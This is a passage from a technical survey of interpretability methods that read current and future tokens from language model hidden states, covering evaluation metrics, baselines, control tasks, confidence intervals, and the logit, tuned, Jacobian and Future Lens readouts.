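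### Accuracy, surprisal and KL divergence

An invented example shows how the usual scores differ. The prompt is "They moved to", the greedy continuation is "New York", and the probe predicts the token at $k=2$ from the hidden state at "to". In this example, only three tokens can follow "New".

| Token | Model's probability $p$ | Probe's probability $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| York | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Jersey | 0.20 | 0.15 |
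| Orleans | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Top-1 accuracy measures how often the probe's first choice is the target. Here the first choice is "Orleans", so the probe scores 0. Top-2 accuracy allows two guesses, and the target, "York", is second, so the probe scores 1. Ma and Rui mainly report top-5 accuracy, which is always at least as high as top-1.

The probe's cross-entropy on a single example is also called surprisal. For "York", which the probe gave a probability of 0.40, it is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ nats. Unlike accuracy, surprisal distinguishes a near miss from a confident error. If the probability had been 0.01, the surprisal would have been 4.6 nats.

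The KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{q_v} = 0.392 + 0.058 - 0.150 = 0.30 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.41, so a paper needs to state the direction. It also needs to state the unit, since 0.30 nats is 0.43 bits and Wang and colleagues report their values in bits.

Pal and colleagues define "precision@k" and "surprisal" differently from the usual definitions. Their precision@k measures how often the probe's first choice is among the model's top $k$ tokens. Here the probe's first choice, "Orleans", is not among the model's top two, so the example fails at $k=2$, although it passes ordinary top-2 accuracy. Their surprisal is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the probe's first choice, which in the example is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.3$ nats instead of 0.92. Their precision at $k=1$ is the same as top-1 accuracy,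 but their precision at higher $k$ and their surprisal are not comparable with figures from papers that use the usual definitions.

### What each baseline rules out

An accuracy of 30 per cent may be good for one text and poor for another. Each baseline below rules out one uninteresting explanation for a probe's success.

| Baseline | What it can use | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | token frequencies only | the probe names common tokens |
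| Bigram | the current token | the probe has learned which tokens follow which |
| Probe on the embedding | the current token's embedding | the same, with equal training data and the same kind of probe |
| Untrained network | the prompt, mixed by random weights | the prompt's words and the probe's own training are enough |
| Small language model | the whole prompt | the text is easy to predict |

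The frequencies should come from the same kind of text as the targets. Ma and Rui counted theirs in the models' own completions, which is right for greedy targets because generated text is more repetitive than ordinary writing.

Researchers who use a bigram baseline at $k=2$ need to explain which token it predicts from. In the phrase "in New York", it could predict "York" from "in", the token at the position the probe reads. Or it could predict "York" from "New", which the probe isn't given, and this would make it a harder baseline to beat. Pal and colleagues counted word pairs in 900,000 Pile documents, and their bigram model was right 20.1 per cent of the time at $k=2$. They describe it only as a bigram model, so it is unclear which version the figure measures. A table of pairs also gives zero probability to any pair missing from it, which makes the baseline's surprisal infinite when such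 a pair occurs, unless the researcher adds a small amount to every count.

The probe on the embedding trains on the same examples as the main probe and can generalise between similar tokens, so it may do better than the table on rare words. But the table can draw on far more text, and a linear map from 4,096 numbers can't reproduce all of its 50,400 × 50,400 entries, so it is best to report both.

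A simple baseline can account for most of a probe's score. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural from the state just before it. The probe was right on 93 per cent of 5,998 test sentences, compared with 66.9 per cent for always answering "plural". A table that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7 per cent, about two thirds of the probe's improvement over always answering "plural".

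The choice of sentences probably explains why the last word was so useful. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between its subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". This was meant to make the set difficult, but it also made a singular noun before the verb a good sign that the verb would be plural. Only the remaining 8 points require information from earlier in the sentence.

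One baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture as the model but random weights. Its hidden states still contain information about the earlier words, and a large probe can learn from this which words tend to follow. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks beat the trained ones at identifying neighbouring words. If a next-token probe does as well on the untrained network's states as on the model's, the model's training contributed nothing to the probe's score. This baseline is easy to run on Pythia, whose published checkpoints include step 0, before any training.

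Pal and colleagues suggest recurrent networks as a further baseline, but neither they nor Ma and Rui compare their probes with a separate small language model. For $k=2$, the small model should read the prompt and generate two tokens of its own, because giving it the correct first token, "New", would give it an advantage over the probe. If it predicts the second token as accurately as the probe does, the large model's hidden state may contain nothing beyond what makes the text generally predictable. A higher score for the small model wouldn't necessarily discredit the probe, because the small model can use nonlinear computation and the whole prompt, while a linear probe has only one vector.

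### Control tasks

A large probe can also score well by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In Wang and colleagues' version for grammatical labels, each word type receives a random label, drawn in the same proportions as the real labels, and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so "garden" might always be labelled a verb. The probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task.

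For next-token targets, the researcher can make control labels by giving every token in the vocabulary a random partner, drawn according to how often each token occurs as a real label. Every position with "in" might then have the label "seven", whatever follows in the text. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real labels minus its score on the control labels. Suppose a full-vocabulary probe scores 30 per cent on the real labels and 24 per cent on the control labels, while a rank-64 probe scores 28 and 9. The smaller probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 19 points rather than 6, so its score is stronger evidence about the hidden state.

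Memorising token pairs is less of a problem when probing for the next token than when probing for grammar, because "York" does tend to follow "New". The control task measures how many arbitrary pairs the probe can store, while the bigram baseline measures how well token pairs predict the next token in real text. A probe can have low selectivity and still clearly beat the bigram baseline.

Selectivity also depends on how the data are divided. In Wang and colleagues' n-gram tasks, no n-gram appeared in both the training and test data, so the control probe could not succeed. Its $R^2$ was negative, which pushed selectivity above the real score and sometimes above 1. In two of their grammatical tasks, selectivity was negative throughout training because a word's identity was easier to read than its place in the sentence structure. The real scores still rose during training, so negative selectivity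 did not mean that the states lacked the information. A next-token control works best if most test tokens also occur in the training data.

Shuffling the labels across all positions is a weaker control. It breaks the connection between "New" and "York", so a probe that has learned only word pairs will still outperform one trained on the shuffled labels. Rotating the hidden states and then retraining a linear probe is not a control. The forum thread began with a report that probes still worked after such a rotation, but this result was guaranteed. If $Q$ is the rotation, a probe with weights $WQ^\top$ gives exactly the same scores on the rotated states as the original probe gave on the unrotated ones, because $WQ^\top Q h = Wh$.

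### Which token do the n-gram readouts concern?

Wang and colleagues measured how well a linear probe can read n-gram statistics from Pythia's states, which seems to bear directly on the bigram baseline. Their targets come from an exact decomposition:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1})$$

The first term on the right measures how common the token is, and the second, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely the previous token makes it. If "York" made up one token in 10,000 but half of the tokens after "New", the equation would be −0.69 = −9.21 + 8.52.

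The paper's measurements almost certainly concern $k=0$, although it introduces these quantities as parts of the next-token log-probability, which suggests $k=1$. Its control task gives random values to "the (previous, current) pair", so the target appears to be the current token's probability. The probes also explained nearly 90 per cent of the variation in the token's frequency at layer 5, which is easy if the token is at the same position as the hidden state but would be remarkable if the model had not yet read it.

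| Target | Best $R^2$, Pythia-1B | Best $R^2$, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the token | 0.886 | 0.890 |
| Probability given one previous token | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| PMI with the previous token | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Probability given two previous tokens | 0.764 | 0.758 |
| What the token two back adds (PMI) | 0.179 | 0.157 |

All the targets are logarithms, and the best layers lie between 3 and 6. The state at "York" seems to encode how common "York" is and, less accurately, how strongly "New" predicts it. Much of the high score for the two-token probability comes from frequency alone, so the separate PMI score is more informative. The score in the last row is low, perhaps partly because counts of rare triples are noisy targets. Wang and colleagues chose the best layer by its test score, but this should matter little with between 2,815 and 12,154 held-out tokens.

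None of these figures shows how well the state at "New" predicts "York". For that, the relevant comparison is between the model's actual next-token predictions and an n-gram table. Wang and colleagues made this comparison too, at about 125,000 positions. The predictions were closest to plain token frequencies very early in training, at step 256 of 143,000 for Pythia-410M and step 128 for Pythia-1B, and then moved away from them. A next-token probe on such an early checkpoint would probably do little better than a unigram baseline.

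### What 1,000 test tokens can resolve

Suppose a linear probe for $k=2$ is right on 292 of 1,000 test tokens, or 29.2 per cent. Pal and colleagues also tested on 1,000 tokens, and their bigram baseline scored 20.1 per cent. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true accuracies for an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

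At 95 per cent confidence ($z = 1.96$), the probe's interval runs from 26.5 to 32.1 per cent and the bigram baseline's from 17.7 to 22.7 per cent. The intervals do not overlap, so 1,000 tokens are enough to show that this probe beats this baseline.

A test set of 1,000 tokens is too small to rank two layers from probe scores of 28 and 30 per cent alone. Two independent scores at about this level must differ by nearly 4 points before the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero. Comparing the probes token by token on the same test set can detect smaller differences. If only the first probe is right on 20 tokens and only the second on 40, the 2-point difference has an interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.5 points. Researchers should therefore save which tokens each probe got right as well as the total.

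The formula assumes that tokens are independent. Ma and Rui apply it to about 21,000 validation tokens from ordinary text and get a half-width of about half a point. But those tokens come from 200 passages, about 105 from each, and tokens in the same passage share a topic, names and sometimes a repeating loop. If results within a passage had a correlation of only 0.05, a modest figure made up for illustration, the 21,000 tokens would be equivalent to about 3,400 independent ones, and the half-width would grow to about 1.2 points.

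A better method is to draw 200 passages at random with replacement, recalculate the accuracy, repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results. Ma and Rui resample prompt pairs this way in their activation patching experiments, which swap hidden states between runs, but not for their probes.

### Testing only where the model is right

Pal and colleagues took their training and test examples only from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This simplifies the analysis, because the corpus token and the greedy token at $k=1$ are then the same. It also removes many difficult positions.

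An invented example shows the effect at $k=2$. Half the positions in a text are easy: the model gets the next token right 90 per cent of the time and the probe is right 50 per cent of the time. At the other, difficult half the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Over all positions the probe's accuracy is 30 per cent. If we keep only the positions where the model was right, the easy ones make up 0.45 of the original text and the difficult ones 0.10, and the probe's accuracy becomes

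$$\frac{0.45 \times 50 + 0.10 \times 10}{0.45 + 0.10} = 42.7 \text{ per cent}$$

The probe has not changed. This calculation assumes that the two successes are unrelated within each half. Any further connection between them would increase the difference.

Pal and colleagues' probes were much more accurate at easy positions. Their most accurate method, which copies the hidden state into a trained prompt, was right at $k=2$ for 26 per cent of tokens when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and for 95 per cent when it was above 90 per cent. Since a model is right more often when it is confident, selecting only its correct predictions gives the test set a larger share of high-confidence positions.

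The filter probably raises the bigram baseline as well, because many easy tokens complete common pairs. If both scores come from the same tokens, comparing them is still fair for those tokens, but neither score estimates accuracy on ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues tested their probes separately on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b had completed correctly and on the 273,000 Pile tokens, which were not filtered this way.

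## Reading the immediate next token at each layer

At $k = 1$, a researcher can read a model's middle layers without training anything, by applying the unembedding directly to their hidden states. In a 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist did this after every layer of GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens.

### The logit lens

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To read layer 20 at some position, the researcher takes the hidden state there, applies the model's final normalisation step, multiplies by the unembedding $W_U$ and takes the softmax:

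$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell}))$$

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction. At layer 20, another 28 layers have yet to add their outputs to the state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens sets the sum of those outputs to zero. It therefore gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

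On the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers often decoded to unrelated words such as "Garland". Somewhat later layers gave words of a plausible type. After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and then a comma, while the text has "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually already ranked near the top.

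In one exception, the first sentence of the prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and the second broke off after "when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma". This only requires copying an earlier word, yet "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers.

The lens sometimes decodes the current token instead of the next one ($k = 1$). This almost never happened in GPT-2 after the embedding layer, but Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top token was often the current one in more than half of the layers. Lys and colleagues saw the same in the early layers of Gemma, where "chord" decoded to "chord". Before calling an early readout a prediction, a researcher should check how highly it ranks the current token.

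### Why early layers defeat it

The logit lens works only if a middle layer represents tokens in the same directions as the last layer, which the architecture does not guarantee. As nostalgebraist notes, one could build a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the hidden state at each layer, and the lens would return nonsense for it. Such rotations are less likely in ordinary models because each layer adds to the existing state, and so can easily leave it unchanged, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

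The directions still drift between layers. In Pythia-12B, the hidden states' pattern of variation changed steadily with depth, and layer 4 introduced two dimensions with far more variance than the rest. Later layers may also add roughly the same vector at every position, which the lens leaves out. If they lower the logit of "the" by 3 on average, then, ignoring normalisation, the lens would overstate the odds of "the" against any other token by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$ throughout the text.

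Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias by averaging the probability of each token over many positions and comparing the lens's averages with the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Because the lens's errors have a predictable direction, we can't treat its readouts across layers as successive revisions of an estimate based on new information.

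### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems by training a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or a gradual drift, and the vector $b_\ell$ supplies the average contribution of the skipped layers. Training starts from $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, which is the plain logit lens, and minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Apart from the normalisation step, the result is a linear probe with $W = W_U A_\ell$.

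Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. For a model with GPT-J's dimensions, that would be about four training tokens per weight, whereas Pal and colleagues' full-vocabulary probes had about 2,000 weights per training token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average surprisal) than the logit lens at every depth, and much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding for each layer instead, but this needed more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse perplexity.

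The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution so that training doesn't reward it for learning more than the model has learned. Training a probe on token labels does reward this. Suppose the training text comes from a magazine that mentions "New Yorker" unusually often. A label-trained probe at "New" learns to favour "Yorker", even if the model ranks "York" first. A tuned lens trained on the same text learns to favour "York", because that is what the model predicts.

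The tuned lens can still learn a statistical shortcut, as long as the shortcut predicts the model's output. If an early state reveals only that the current word is "primary", the lens can learn that the model usually predicts "school" after it. If the state reveals nothing usable at all, the best the lens can do is output a constant distribution $q$, and the one that minimises the loss is the average of the model's predictions $p$:

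$$\arg\min_q \; \mathbb{E}\left[D(p \,\|\, q)\right] = \mathbb{E}[p]$$

This average favours common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers the tuned lens's top choices were mostly common tokens, while the logit lens's were mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper attributes the rare tokens to the logit lens's inability to decode those layers. The common tokens could be the model's real early guesses, or the tuned lens could be defaulting to the average. Comparing the tuned lens's output with the constant distribution $\mathbb{E}[p]$ would show whether the lens had extracted any information from the state.

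Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depends on the same parts of the state as the model. They searched for directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In Pythia-160M, the lens and the model also changed more similarly in later layers than in earlier ones, so readouts from early layers are less trustworthy.

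The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out yes-or-no questions and got much the same results, although this was an exploratory check with a single training run.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) developed a similar correction at the same time, but fitted it to the hidden states instead of the predictions. For any two layers, they used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps the earlier state to the later one. If the later layer is the last, the unembedding turns the estimated state into token scores.

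Fitting the final state by squared error needs far less data, because every position supplies a whole vector to fit. For the 48-layer GPT-2, the fit used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. But squared error counts mistakes in all directions of the final state equally, including directions that hardly affect the logits.

In early layers, the shortcut and the model had the same top prediction 28 to 45 per cent of the time. The shortcut beat the direct readout by more than 20 points up to layer 44. A bigram table would probably get some of the same early-layer predictions right, because those layers have had little chance to gather context. In a 24-layer GPT-2, maps fitted on Wikipedia and tested on news sentences, or the reverse, lost between 5.5 and 8 per cent of their accuracy, so they had learned some features specific to their training text.

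A matrix applied to one position can't bring in information from other positions. So when the shortcut succeeds from layer 10, the state there already held enough information to identify the model's choice. Yom Din and colleagues also replaced individual parts of the later layers with linear maps. Replacing attention reduced accuracy less than replacing the feed-forward parts, and they suggest that late attention matters only in "more delicate cases". The "plasma" sentence may be one such case, since the model had to retrieve a word from earlier in the text.

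*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks such a map by passing the hidden state through a bottleneck one hundredth the size of the hidden dimension. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the bottleneck would be 16 numbers wide and would reduce the map from 2.56 million weights to 51,200.

### The next token, the current one and the ones before

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, one for each layer and each token offset from $k = -3$ to $k = 1$. On unseen text from the Pile, Llama-2-7b's next-token accuracy rose through the layers while accuracy for the current and previous tokens gradually fell. Voita and colleagues had already found the same opposing trends for the current and next tokens, using a different method and a much smaller model.

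Probe accuracy fell much more suddenly at the last token of a name. Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on factual prompts about subjects such as "Star Wars". At "Wars", the probes for the current and preceding tokens lost accuracy sharply within the first layers. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and did not appear at other tokens in the prompts. The last tokens of ordinary words that the tokeniser had split, such as "astern" in "northeastern", showed a drop similar to that at the last tokens of names. The Wikipedia test for Llama-2-7b included 80,606 of these split-word endings. Llama-3-8b showed a similar pattern.

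Feucht and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order in which the model reads tokens. After "Space", the next word could be "Needle", "Jam" or "Station". The model has the whole name only at "Needle", so this is the first position where it can look up that the name refers to a building in Seattle. The same would apply to "Garden" in "Madison Square Garden is located in". The word's own meaning doesn't help locate a sports arena, so a representation of the arena can replace the representation of the word.

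Feucht and colleagues argue that the early loss of the old tokens is not due to the probes having seen too few names in training, because sequences from names and from other text were about equally common in the training data. Next-token accuracy also keeps rising long after the drop, so the old tokens do not simply fade as the next one takes their place.

They then tried to use the drop to detect which token sequences a model treats as units. Their score compares the probability the probes give to the right tokens at layer 1 and layer 9, and rises when the tokens inside a sequence become harder to read. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9 per cent were split words or names, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which 5 per cent were. It missed more than 98 per cent of the split words and names in the articles, so the drop is clearer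 as an average than as a way to identify individual units.

Their name for the effect, "erasure", is also stronger than the evidence supports. The probes show that a single linear map shared by all tokens can no longer recover "Wars" from the state. Since different prompts produce different states, the information is still there in some form.

### A readout of words that may come later

The newest lens estimates what a hidden state makes a model likely to say, either immediately or later on. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ changes the final-layer state at the same position and every later position $t'$, then averaged these derivatives over 1,000 prompts:

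$$J_\ell = \underset{t' \geq t}{\mathrm{average}}\; \frac{\partial h^{L}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}, \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h^{\ell})$$

Here $L$ is the last layer.

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell = I$. Unlike the tuned lens, it measures effects instead of correlations. Suppose one direction of the state records that a text is a recipe and another promotes "salt". The tuned lens may give weight to both because they tend to occur together. If the later layers don't use the recipe direction, its derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens gives it no weight.

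The final state at $t'$ predicts the token at $t'+1$, so each derivative corresponds to the offset $k = t' - t + 1$. The average mixes $k = 1$ with every larger offset. A word at the top of the list may therefore be one the model will write several tokens later, and the lens does not show when.

In one example, the model completed a rhyme whose first line was "The soldier marched into the night." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "fight" direction with the "light" direction, the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

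But many words in the readout never appear in the output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". It switched to "edly", the actual next token, only in the last few layers. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore warns against reading the lens as a next-token prediction. The lens predicts $k = 1$ poorly at most depths, with accuracy that was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slowly through the middle and jumped just before the output.

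Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps, because it tends to skip ahead to the final answer. This tendency comes from training the lens to match the model's final output, and it is an advantage when estimating the model's next-token distribution. The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

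Other groups have already adapted it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama models and fitted one for Gemma from 100 text sequences. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and averages the derivatives separately for each, because a single average may not suit any one context well. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares a transformer with a Bayes filter, the optimal method for inferring hidden variables from a sequence, and reports that the lens recovers directions associated with those variables without labels.

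### What a rising curve shows

How measured next-token accuracy changes with depth depends heavily on the readout, as well as the model. The sizes below are for one layer of a model with GPT-J's dimensions.

| Readout | What determines its weights | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the model's unembedding alone | none to fit |
| Linear shortcut | the final hidden state | 16.8 million |
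| Tuned lens | the model's next-token distribution | 16.8 million |
| Probe on token labels | the next token in the text | 206.4 million |
| Jacobian lens | average effects on present and later outputs | 16.8 million, computed without training |

If accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the readout can extract the next token at more positions. A steady rise across layers does not mean that individual predictions change gradually. Suppose the readout switches from a wrong token to the right one at 1,000 positions, with 100 of them switching at each of ten layers. Accuracy rises by 10 points per layer, although each prediction changes in a single layer.

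A probe can also predict the next token correctly before the model has settled on one. For example, it may guess "school" from "primary" while later layers still have to work out whether "school" fits the context. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Jacobian lens for Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42 and finally the answer, 49. The first two were steps in the calculation and shouldn't be counted as wrong early guesses.

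Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The tuned lens recovered the right answer most often at an intermediate layer, and by the last layer its accuracy had fallen to chance. A researcher who stopped at the intermediate layer would have concluded that the models were about to answer correctly.

They also tried to measure when a prediction settles by counting the layers until the top token stops changing. If harder questions need more layers, this count should be higher for examples that the model took longer to learn in training. For Pythia-12B on a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between layer count and learning time was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the layer at which a prediction appears to settle depends partly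 on the lens.

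## Reading tokens two or more steps ahead

A language model's unembedding matrix reads out the next token ($k = 1$), but the model has no such matrix for the token after that ($k = 2$). To find out whether the state at "in" already determines "York", researchers have to build their own readout, and the answer depends heavily on the kind they build.

### Four readers for one hidden state

Pal and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on decoding tokens this far ahead from a single hidden state, compared four readers on GPT-J. Two are linear probes, which map the state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ either to token scores or to an estimate of the final-layer state just before the target token:

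$$\hat{z}_{t+k} = W_k h_t^{\ell} + b_k \qquad\qquad \hat{h}_{t+k-1}^{L} = A_k h_t^{\ell} + a_k$$

The other two readers use GPT-J itself as the decoder. To read layer 14, we run "Madison Square Garden is located in" and copy the state at "in" after that layer. We then run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" followed by an opening quotation mark, and overwrite the layer-14 state at its last position with the copy. Layers 15 to 28 then run with the copied state in place. The second prompt does not mention the arena, so if GPT-J now outputs "New", the information must have come from the copied vector.

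Pal and colleagues wrote four fixed prompts of this sort. A fixed prompt may fail even when the state contains the information, so they also trained a prompt made of ten vectors that take the place of token embeddings. For each layer, they left GPT-J unchanged and adjusted these vectors to minimize the KL divergence between the output after the transplant and the original run's output.

A learned prompt has only 40,960 trained parameters, compared with 16.8 million for the linear map to a hidden state, and Pal and colleagues trained it on a tenth as much data. It is still a far more powerful probe because it uses all the layers of GPT-J above the transplant. In terms of usable information, its permitted predictors include nonlinear functions that no linear probe can compute.

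The scores below are the percentage of 1,000 test tokens for which the reader's top prediction matched GPT-J's. Each is the best score across all layers.

| Reader | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, to hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear, to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
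| Bigram table | – | 20.1 | – | – |

The learned prompt scores 19 points higher than the better linear probe at $k = 2$ and 31 points higher at $k = 4$. Pal and colleagues trained these prompts for $k = 2$ and reused them at the other offsets. Prompts they trained for later offsets did poorly at $k = 2$.

The learned prompt's accuracy at $k = 2$ rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26 per cent at the lowest confidence to 57 per cent when confidence was between 30 and 60 per cent, 77 per cent when it was between 60 and 90, and 95 per cent at the highest. Pal and colleagues conclude that users can generally trust the readout where the model is confident. But high confidence is common in the middle of a word or a stock phrase, where the token after next is easy to guess from the text alone. They don't report the bigram table's accuracy by confidence level, so we can't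 tell how much of the rise comes from the hidden state.

The learned prompt scored 44, 42 and 37 per cent at $k = 2$, 3 and 4 on names of several tokens, slightly below its overall scores, so names do not explain the result. The type of token at the reading position mattered more. At layer 14, the learned prompt scored 51.9 per cent and the linear map to a hidden state scored 20.8 per cent after a lower-case token that begins with a space, which is usually a whole word or the start of one. After a lower-case fragment from inside a word, they scored 32.5 and 25.2 per cent respectively.

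### "Marty McFly from"

Pal and colleagues used the learned prompt to build a visual tool that shows four decoded tokens for every layer and position. In their example, GPT-J continues "Marty McFly from" with the film title "Back to the Future". At "from", the early layers decode to places such as Oklahoma and Austria. From about layer 7, the word "movie" appears after the place name. Layer 13 gives "Boston movie", an opening quotation mark and then "Back", layer 17 gives "movie Back to the", and layer 25 gives the full title.

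Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe information about the distant future as "very common" in hidden states on the web page for *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*. The layer-25 readout is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because once the lens has produced "Back to the", GPT-J hardly needs a transplanted state to add "Future". The middle layers are more convincing. At layer 13, the first decoded token is "Boston", which gives no hint of the film, but the film's title begins three tokens later.

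### The readers do not get the same input

In the paper's equations, the two linear probes receive only the hidden state, while both transplant methods also receive the tokens that GPT-J generated in the original run (teacher forcing). At $k = 4$, a transplant method therefore gets the state and three correct tokens, which would be "New York City" in the arena example. If the experiments followed the equations, the table compares methods that received different inputs.

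An invented example shows how much knowing the intervening token could matter. Suppose the state at some middle layer supports a 60 per cent guess that the next token is "New", and "York" follows "New" 70 per cent of the time and never follows anything else. An ideal predictor given only that state can assign "York" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent, but it can assign 70 per cent if it is given "New" along with the same state.

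Teacher forcing would also explain why the fixed prompt's score in the table rises with distance, from 20.8 to 36.5 per cent, while both linear probes get steadily worse on the same test tokens. The rise is odd because a single state is unlikely to reveal more about the fourth token than about the second. But with teacher forcing, a transplant run at $k = 4$ has three correct tokens of context, compared with one at $k = 2$, and GPT-J is good at continuing text from three tokens.

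The size of the errors also fits this explanation. Pal and colleagues report a surprisal score, which here measures how improbable the reader's first choice is under GPT-J. At $k = 2$ the score averages 4.5 for the learned prompt and 14.1 and 15.3 for the linear probes. If the previous token is "New", a reader with access to it will rarely make a worse mistake than "Jersey", while a reader without it may predict "the", which has almost no probability under GPT-J after "New". The nonlinear layers in the learned prompt could also reduce such errors, so the gap doesn't prove the explanation.

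The bigram baseline's unclear input matters here too. If the baseline predicts from "in", it has less information than any of the four readers, and only its comparison with the linear probes is fair. The better probe's 9-point lead would then measure what the hidden state adds to the identity of the current token. If the baseline predicts from "New", the fair comparison is with the transplants. The learned prompt's 28-point lead would then be evidence about the hidden state, but the fixed prompt, at 20.8 per cent, would do no better than a table of word pairs.

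A simple control would resolve most of this by keeping the prompt and the appended tokens but replacing the transplanted state with one from an unrelated text. Only the resulting drop in accuracy would count as information from the state. Alternatively, one could give the linear probes the embeddings of the tokens in between as extra input. The paper has no baseline for $k = 3$ or $k = 4$. At $k = 4$, 19 per cent of the tokens GPT-J generated were punctuation, so a probe that had learned to guess commas and full stops would get some of them right without using the context.

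### Why the learned prompt peaks in the middle

At $k = 1$, every method in *Future Lens* does best at or near the last layer, but at $k = 2$ the learned prompt does best at layer 14, halfway through the model. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode the later tokens.

The transplant itself produces part of this pattern. A copied state can affect later positions only through attention in the layers above it. A state copied into layer 14 has 14 such layers above it, but one copied into layer 28 has none, so it determines the next token and has no effect on any token after that. Accuracy at $k = 2$ would therefore fall towards the last layers even if the last-layer state contained a perfect record of "York".

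The effect is visible in the "Marty McFly" example, where the lens at layer 28 still decodes "Back" at "from" but continues with "future" and a full stop instead of "to the Future". The layer-28 scores at $k \geq 2$ are the missing control, because they measure how well the prompt and the appended tokens predict the output without information from the hidden state. The paper plots these scores but gives numbers only for the best layers.

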